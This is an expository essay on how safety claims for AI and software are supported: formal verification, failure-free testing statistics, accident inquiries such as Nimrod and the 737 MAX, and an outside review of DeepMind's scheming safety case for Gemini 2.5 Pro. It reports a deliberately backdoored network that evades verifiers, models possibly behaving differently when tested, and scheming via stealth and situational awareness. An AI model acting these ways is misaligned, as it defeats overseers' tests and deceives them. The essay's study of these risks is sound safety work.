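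Szász and colleagues hid such sums as switches inside a network that reads handwritten digits. One version read 98.11% of the digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected a switch that depended on a precision other than the verifier's own. In another version, the switch depended on the order in which the numbers were added, and processing ten images at a time instead of one flipped it on one common set-up.

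These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. The experiment matters most to a hospital that buys a model from someone it does not fully trust. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the installed network would still calculate differently from the verifier. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and order of operations on the system that runs the network, and having the verifier use the same ones. The hospital's safety claim would then have to specify the hardware and software as part of the operating context.

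Finally, the verifier may have bugs. Of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the program in fourth place had 94. For most questions, the organisers do not know the right answer in advance and discover a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample. A verifier with no recorded errors may therefore still be unsound. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, which makes it easier to trust.

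### Proofs that nobody has read

The program in second place had no wrong answers on record. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. AI now writes proofs as well as verifiers. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October 2026, after its model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Some came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that ten other results cost under $2,000 each, though the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company did not disclose how many failed attempts it had paid for.

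This weakens a famous objection to verifying software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, discussed it, simplified it and used it in their own work. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs deserved much less trust, because they are so long and dull that nobody would do this for them.

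A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean. An OpenAI model recently settled a question left open by Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, though he expected to need time to digest it. Mathematicians have also taken many human proofs on trust. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated results and relied on others who had presumably read the proofs.

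The social process still continues, however. Lean had already checked the Exponential Time Hypothesis proof, but Xu Yue's report in China Science Daily (2026) describes plans for a version that people can read in full, followed by one review meeting online and another in person. Szeider examined whether the statement Lean had verified was the one people cared about, and found that it was, although with a slightly weaker bound than the one in the manuscript.

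Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person, such as Szeider, has to judge whether the statement means what people intended. That was manageable for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is short and which experts all understand in the same way, but there is no agreed formal version of "the ventilator system is acceptably safe". De Millo and colleagues made a similar point in 1979, arguing that what people want from a program starts out as an informal idea, so at least one step on the way to a formal statement has to be informal.

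Easier proof still makes it worthwhile to verify many things that used to take too much work. For the hospital, the best candidates may be in the ordinary software around the model. For example, an AI could prove that the program never shows one patient's advice on another patient's screen, a property that is easy to state exactly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that proof play a central part in making powerful AI safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Developers would have to provide such guarantees above some level of risk or capability. The evidence would have to meet a standard of "high confidence", which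 is compatible with fallible knowledge.

Engineers can already prove safety properties of very small systems. In the 2026 competition, one set of 12 questions combined a controller with a model of the machine it controls, described by two to six numbers. Verifiers had to prove that a system that starts in a safe region obeys its safety limits and never leaves the region. This is the same condition that Rueß and Burton wrote as EB(S) ⊆ S for an emergency brake. The best verifiers proved it in six cases and found violations in the other six.

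Critics doubt that the approach can extend much beyond such cases. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a symbolic model, and that nobody has an accurate enough model of a human body or a society.

A world model can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen, and Rushby recommends such models for safety cases generally. A simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact rate of deceleration in each situation, but a safety argument may need only the maximum stopping distance, which is easier to check and harder to get wrong. This approach works well for brakes but is much less promising for the news recommender that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, because its specification would need a mathematical definition of misinformation.

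Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to develop these methods. Proofs that are easier to produce help mainly with the verifier. The world model is harder to improve. For example, another set of questions in the competition involves proving that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but the drone in the proof is a neural network that researchers trained to imitate a real one. How well the proof applies to the real drone depends on how accurately the network imitates it.

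Even a little doubt about the world model can greatly increase the risk that a team must allow for, however strong the proof. Suppose a verifier proves that each recommendation carries at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of death if the hospital's model of its patients is right. If the team is 99% confident in that model, it can conclude from the proof alone only that the risk is at most 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. The true risk is almost certainly far lower, since not every patient would die if the model were inaccurate, but the team needs evidence about actual patients to justify a lower figure.

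## What testing and records of use can establish

The hospital can gather evidence about actual patients by running the ventilator system on past cases or by counting its successes and failures on the ward. If the system has worked many times and seldom failed, its failure rate is probably low. The number of trials limits how low a rate the hospital can infer, and nobody can run enough trials to establish how often the rarest failures occur.

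### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that the failure rate is below p, testers choose n so that a system with a rate of p would get through at most one time in 20:

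(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so the smallest n is roughly 3/p. For a rate of one in 1,000, the exact minimum is 2,995 trials.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 recommendations | 3,000 | 6 years, at 500 recommendations a year |
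| 1 in 10,000 recommendations | 30,000 | 60 years, at the same pace |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years on one copy |

A thousand hospitals using the same model could together make 30,000 recommendations in about three weeks. But if one of those recommendations caused a death, they would need about 47,000 to support the same claim, because a single failure raises the number required from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

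*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95% confidence" such a test provides means that a system over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that a system that passed is within the limit. If ten of 100 systems never fail, the other 90 fail on average once in 1,000 trials, and each goes through 3,000 trials, then all ten good systems will pass, along with about four or five of the others. Almost a third of the systems that pass will be bad. To work out the chance that a system is safe, people also need to know how likely it was to be safe before the test.

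### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

For civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. The requirement is not excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems, but nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets it.

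Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. Seeing that failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

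Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed may not save engineers the time they had hoped. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures and leaves those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

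Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers' mistakes are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Testing also cannot rule out rare joint failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see it.

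Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input and that testers can run much faster than in real use. The ventilator model makes one prediction an hour for each patient. If a computer takes a tenth of a second for each case, it can run 30,000 cases in under an hour. But every case requires a patient's record and a trustworthy judgement of whether that patient was ready for extubation. The hospital could generate artificial patients, but would have to show that they resemble real ones.

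Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible, but assessors had to worry more about whether the simulation and the test oracle were right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ each time it had to act, while a newer reactor design needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on the dependability that people can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence its owners can afford to collect.

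### What confidence before testing adds

Someone who starts with no knowledge of a system learns little from a record without failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, under one mathematical definition of complete ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another t hours without failure. To give even odds on the next million hours after a 1,000-hour test, someone would have to be nearly that confident before the test.

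That earlier confidence could come from how engineers designed and checked the system. Rushby combines it with the chance of failure in a formula from work by Strigini and Povyakalo:

P(survive n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)ⁿ

Here n is the number of independent demands, or occasions when the system has to act correctly. The term p_nf is the probability that the system is "nonfaulty", meaning that it contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. The term p_F|f is the probability that a system with such a fault fails on a single demand. A nonfaulty system survives any number of demands, so the formula adds the probability that the system is nonfaulty to the probability that it is faulty but survives all n demands.

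Suppose a team is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and a faulty version would fail on average once in 10,000 demands. A faulty version would have a 37% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failing, so the system's overall chance of doing so is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 0.94.

| Number of demands | Chance of survival if the system is certainly faulty | Chance of survival with 90% confidence in no faults |
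|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.90 |

The last column never falls below 0.90, however many demands the system faces. Rushby argues that this is how aircraft certification can work even though nobody can test for a billion hours. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type, which may mean a hundred million flights or more. A short test alone cannot support a claim that failures are that unlikely, but strong evidence that the software has no faults does.

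The hardest quantity to estimate is p_F|f, since nobody knows how often an undiscovered fault would make a system fail. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids guessing by using the value that gives the lowest chance of future survival, given the failure-free record so far. This value is low enough for a faulty system to have survived so far, but high enough for it to fail later. If a faulty system failed on half of its demands, ten successes in a row would almost prove that the system had no fault. An assessor who assumes, out of caution, that any faulty system fails often will therefore become confident too quickly.

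Even with the worst value, prior confidence helps a great deal. A team that starts with 90% confidence that there are no faults, and then sees a year without failure, can be at least 97% confident of another such year. If it starts with 50% confidence, the figure is 83%. With 90% prior confidence, a record without failures over a tenth of a system's planned life gives about a 93% chance that the system will run without failure for the rest.

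A single failure reduces p_nf to zero, because a system without faults could not have failed. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength of the method. When a product thought to be free of design faults fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

### Where a figure of 0.9 could come from

Rushby interprets 90% confidence to mean that if engineers assessed ten systems in the same way, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. Supporting such a claim requires a track record, which aviation has. Rushby reports that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest level of DO-178C, the industry's guideline for aircraft software, or of its predecessor. This holds for the Boeing 737 MAX too, because the fault was in the requirements.

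Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for such a track record. If a method of development has succeeded n times without a failure, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 0.9. But the formula assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. It also assumes that people can recognise a success. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people can be sure a past product ran for a long time without trouble, but not that it was free of faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to check whether following the standards justifies this kind of confidence.

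A p_nf of 0.9 is much harder to justify for a learned model. The ventilator model was wrong in 18% of the cases it classified as ready for extubation, so if every wrong prediction counts as a fault, p_nf is zero and only the second half of the formula remains. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose software "cannot be expected to be fault-free" because it uses imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

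Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a weaker condition that a learned model might meet, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". If a team were 90% confident that the ventilator system causes serious harm less than once in a million recommendations, its chance of getting through 10,000 recommendations without serious harm would be at least 89%. If the team were 90% confident that the system never causes serious harm, the chance would be at least 90%, which is only slightly better. The hospital would still need a reason for the 90% confidence. The best reason would be long records of safe use from a large group of similar models, developed and checked in the same way. Medicine does not yet have such a group for machine learning in intensive care.

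The hospital could more easily justify a high figure for something simpler than the model. Zhao and colleagues note that makers of self-driving cars often add a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, and that engineers may be able to build it without machine learning. The hospital could install a small program that hides the model's advice until a nurse records a successful breathing trial. Engineers could check that program thoroughly and might be 90% confident that it had no faults. That confidence would cover only the harm the program prevents, not harm to a patient who passes the trial but still cannot cope without the tube.

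### When a good record stops applying

These calculations assume that the system is the same one that produced the record, that the trials are independent, and that the setting has not changed. Ordinary events can make any of these assumptions false.

After an update, the hospital no longer has the same system. Even a repair can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, only a long period of use without failure can give confidence that it hasn't. They report that in some large systems, further repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a model can change its behaviour much more than repairing a line of ordinary code. Rueß and Burton point out that most methods of testing neural networks nevertheless assume a fixed network.

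On the strictest view, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero after each update. Zhao and colleagues allow assessors to use some of the old record if they can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates compare, such as that the new version is probably no worse. For a retrained model, assessors need separate evidence for that belief, because the new version may have a better average score and still do worse for patients with lung disease.

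Rare inputs often arrive together, which can make trials dependent. In a bad flu season, a ward might receive 30 patients in a week with the same unusual lung damage. If the model is wrong about one of them, it may well be wrong about many. Three thousand successes in quieter months would then be weaker evidence than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, testing the model on 3,000 copies of one patient's record amounts to a single trial.

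Salako and Zhao calculated how doubts about independence affect an assessor's confidence. If the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that successes come in runs, a long enough record without failure can lower confidence in the system. A very good system would produce a flawless record, but so would tests that were too easy or an oracle that missed failures. As the record grows, easy tests and a faulty oracle become harder to dismiss as explanations.

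The effect is milder if the system might have no faults, but successful tests can still raise confidence only so far. Suppose an assessor starts with 70% confidence that a system is free of faults and 10% confidence that successes come in runs. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence that the system is within its limit will never exceed about 88%, however many tests succeed. Sometimes a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they would show that the tests could detect failures and that failures did not come in clusters.

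A new group of users changes the setting. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An early and well-known example from medicine is a sepsis-prediction model made by the American health-records company Epic and used by hundreds of hospitals. Epic had reported an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

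In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model scored only 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

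In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had since revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes suggest that Michigan's patients were not the only reason for the lower score. A model that partly relies on antibiotic orders may be detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and a warning is then of little use to that doctor. The hospital with the ventilator system should therefore check whether its patients are similar to those in the original test and whether that test measured what its own clinicians need to know.

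A record can also lack details that assessors need. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned action. In their invented log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one type of traffic, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show only four failures, all of which might have been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to be cautious. On the ward, a log that counts "wrong recommendations" without distinguishing early from late extubation would have the same weakness.

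Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. If the monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, that does not show that the car needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on a simulation. Similarly, when a clinician follows advice to keep a patient on the ventilator, nobody sees whether the patient could have breathed without it that day. The hospital will therefore find it easier to count extubations that came too early than ones that came too late.

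### Estimating rare failures of language models

If a language model passes 3,000 random tests, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. But the model may answer a billion requests, and a failure rate just under that limit would mean almost a million failures.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are practically unlimited. Tests cannot rule out every failure for that reason, but they can still be used to estimate a failure rate. The 3/p rule works however many requests are possible, as long as the tests are a random sample of the requests that users will make. The greater difficulty is that nobody can draw that sample before release, and some users will look for requests that make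 the model fail. Navaie also doubts that a target such as 10⁻⁹ makes sense for AI alignment, which lacks the stable conditions and long accident records of aviation.

A language model may answer the same request differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to estimate the probability that a given request will produce a particular harmful response, even if that response has never appeared in a test. If the probability is one in 10,000, ten attempts will probably not produce the harmful response, but if 10,000 people make the request, at least one of them probably will receive it.

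Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of requests, in some cases a thousand times as many. The method predicted several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studied very rare single-word outputs in small models. One of its methods, importance sampling, picks inputs that are likely to produce the output and then corrects for having picked them too often. An input 1,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use counts for a thousandth as much. Importance sampling gave better estimates than testing the same number of ordinary inputs.

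Both approaches can reveal a danger that 3,000 ordinary tests would miss, so a developer can fix it before release. They give weaker evidence that a danger is absent. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies, because a trend that holds across a thousand requests may not hold across a billion. The estimates cover only the behaviours that testers thought to look for, and they could be too low if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

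### What the record of driverless cars supports

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/p rule to self-driving cars. The American fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

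Zhao and colleagues show how prior confidence changes this distance. Suppose engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than the human average, and an assessor has some confidence before road testing that they have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues assume that a car that falls short is only just too dangerous, which is the hardest case to detect. Their formula gives these distances for a final confidence of 95%.

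| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the necessary testing feasible. But an assessor who starts with little confidence needs even more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated.

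Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven about as far as the original figure. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence about injury crashes, because they are frequent enough to measure their rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its cars match the human injury rate. Deaths are much rarer. A fleet exactly as dangerous as American drivers in 2013 would average about three deaths in 270 million miles, and could easily have one or five by chance. The 82% figure therefore does not show that the cars cause 82% fewer deaths. The miles also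 come from several versions of the software, so they are better evidence about the fleet's history than about the version on the road today.

In November 2026, Waymo's cars showed a problem that the injury rate had not revealed. According to Fortune, several of them entered a closed construction area on a California freeway, and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

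These events do not contradict the injury figures. Suppose a car passes a closed freeway once every million miles, does something dangerous in one of every ten such cases, and injures someone in one of every 100 dangerous acts. At these invented rates, 270 million miles would include 27 dangerous acts but probably no injuries from them. The average injury rate would look excellent, and engineers who watched only that rate would not discover the problem.

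Anyone writing a safety case for driverless taxis therefore needs to specify which claim the miles driven support. The cars can have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still respond unacceptably to closed roads. A few hundred tests at simulated road closures could be more useful for checking that response than another hundred million ordinary miles. Once Waymo changes the software to deal with closed roads, it will have to show that the new version still drives as safely everywhere else.

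## Safety cases examined by accident inquiries and outside reviewers

The people responsible for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, also relied on its long record of use. The Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years when one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet about 18 months earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry into the loss and published the findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

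### Why the Nimrod safety case failed

On Nimrod XV230, a duct carrying very hot air ran near fuel pipes in a bay low in the fuselage. The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. The manufacturer's successor connected an air-conditioning unit in about 1979 and added a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that the duct or the parts attached to it had ignited it in the bay. If so, the fire may have started even though every part of the aircraft worked as its designers intended.

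BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, wrote most of the safety case. A project team at the ministry finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books. The ministry's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, compares the contents of the safety case with the real aircraft.

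| What the people responsible relied on | What was true of the aircraft | Type of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and put out a fire. | The bay had no such system. | Undermining |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight. | Undermining |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air in it. | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition. | Undermining |
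| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006. | Rebutting |
| The fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. | The permanent refuelling system was only about 17 years old. | Undercutting |

The leak records rebut the subclaim that leaks were improbable. If the figure of one in a million hours referred to a whole aircraft, it would take about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously to average one leak a fortnight. The record of 30 years of flying was real, but much of it came from aircraft without the permanent refuelling system, so it was weak evidence about the aircraft of 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved nevertheless assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork.

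BAE Systems had also left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was in both groups. These gaps are an undercutting defeater for the whole case, because nobody can infer that an aircraft is acceptably safe from an analysis that leaves 40% of its hazards unresolved. Nobody had examined the open hazards and knowingly accepted them, so they were not residual doubts either. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "tolerable", for reasons that the executive summary calls inadequate and unrealistic.

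At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished its work on the Nimrod safety case, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base could have explained that the duct stayed hot in flight, but they had taken no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

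Pressure from above made these failures more likely. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, describes a logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while the Nimrods flew more missions. A review team had warned in 1998 that falling resources and rising demands threatened safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

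### Why the document did not amount to knowledge

The safety claim for the Nimrod was false, so on the traditional account of knowledge nobody knew it. The aircraft's design is better evidence that the claim was false than the explosion, which alone doesn't establish this, just as a single death wouldn't establish that the ventilator system's safety claim was false. Refuelling could bring fuel to a duct hot enough to ignite it, in a bay where nothing would put out the fire. The ministry's manual concludes that the risks were not as low as was reasonably practicable, which was the standard the fleet had to meet.

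Some philosophers would count a well-justified belief as knowledge even if it is false, but this belief does not qualify under their account either, because the RAF already had the information that would have overturned it. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and seep back into the fuselage. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, an incident that Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

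The Nimrod therefore differs from the Aloha Airlines 737, whose engineers had good reasons to believe a mistaken theory. Inspecting a Nimrod and asking its crew how they used it could have revealed most of the errors in its safety case, without any new theory. A hospital could make the same kind of mistake by writing that clinicians always test a patient's breathing before removing the tube, without checking what the night staff do.

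Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other industries. The inquiry into the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had already heard that outside consultants wrote safety cases which staff did not use, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

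### The Boeing 737 MAX and requirements that were wrong

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

The software apparently did what its requirements specified, which allowed it to act on readings from one sensor and to act again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without reproducing the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

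In simplified form, the argument's first premise is that the software meets its requirements, and its second is that an aircraft whose software meets those requirements is acceptably safe. Together they imply that the aircraft is acceptably safe, but the second premise was false. An assessor could find a fault in the reasoning by studying the argument alone, but to find Boeing's mistake, someone had to learn how pilots behave when many alarms go off at once.

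The type of defeater depends on how the author writes the argument. Evidence that the premise about the requirements is false is an undermining defeater if the author states that premise, but an undercutting defeater if the author goes directly from the software tests to the safety of the aircraft. Stating the premise gives reviewers the clear target that Rushby recommends.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

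In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming. It did not try to prove that the model had no such aims, which would be harder to test.

The argument has two branches. One holds that an AI could cause severe harm in this way (H) only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans (S) and a basic awareness of its own situation (A). The other holds that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, based on its performance in a set of tests. In symbols:

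H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

Therefore, not H

This argument is valid, so any objection must concern its premises, the evidence for them, or the meaning of its terms. A team led by Stephen Barrett looked for such objections in an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four months of one person's time in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft.

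The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming because the safety case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

It was also unclear which system the argument covered. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and other software around it. DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment", which could mean use by some of its own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind also didn't say how long the argument would remain valid, although it depends on the system lacking certain abilities,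 some of which developers are working to improve.

These omissions are a more basic problem than a defeater, because readers cannot tell which claim they are supposed to believe. The tests might justify the claim for a model without tools in a small research group, but not for a model with access to Google's main services.

### Accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind supported the first branch by comparing AI to human employees. It argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents as counterexamples.

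On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Losses in the United Kingdom alone were estimated at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a mistake, and nobody had acted covertly.

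Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike failure counts as severe harm by their definition. But one example is enough to refute a statement that something cannot happen, so the CrowdStrike failure is a rebutting defeater for the statement about human employees and an undermining defeater for the argument that uses that statement as a premise.

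DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, while its argument concerns an AI that deliberately pursues its own aims, and it could limit the premise to deliberate harm. The narrower premise would still need support, and the reviewers found little in the paper. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph about how well companies have overseen their staff in the past, with no formal threat model or worked examples. DeepMind also cited two papers as expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary. The reviewers thought these showed that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a basic level is the right threshold.

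### How much the tests supported the claim

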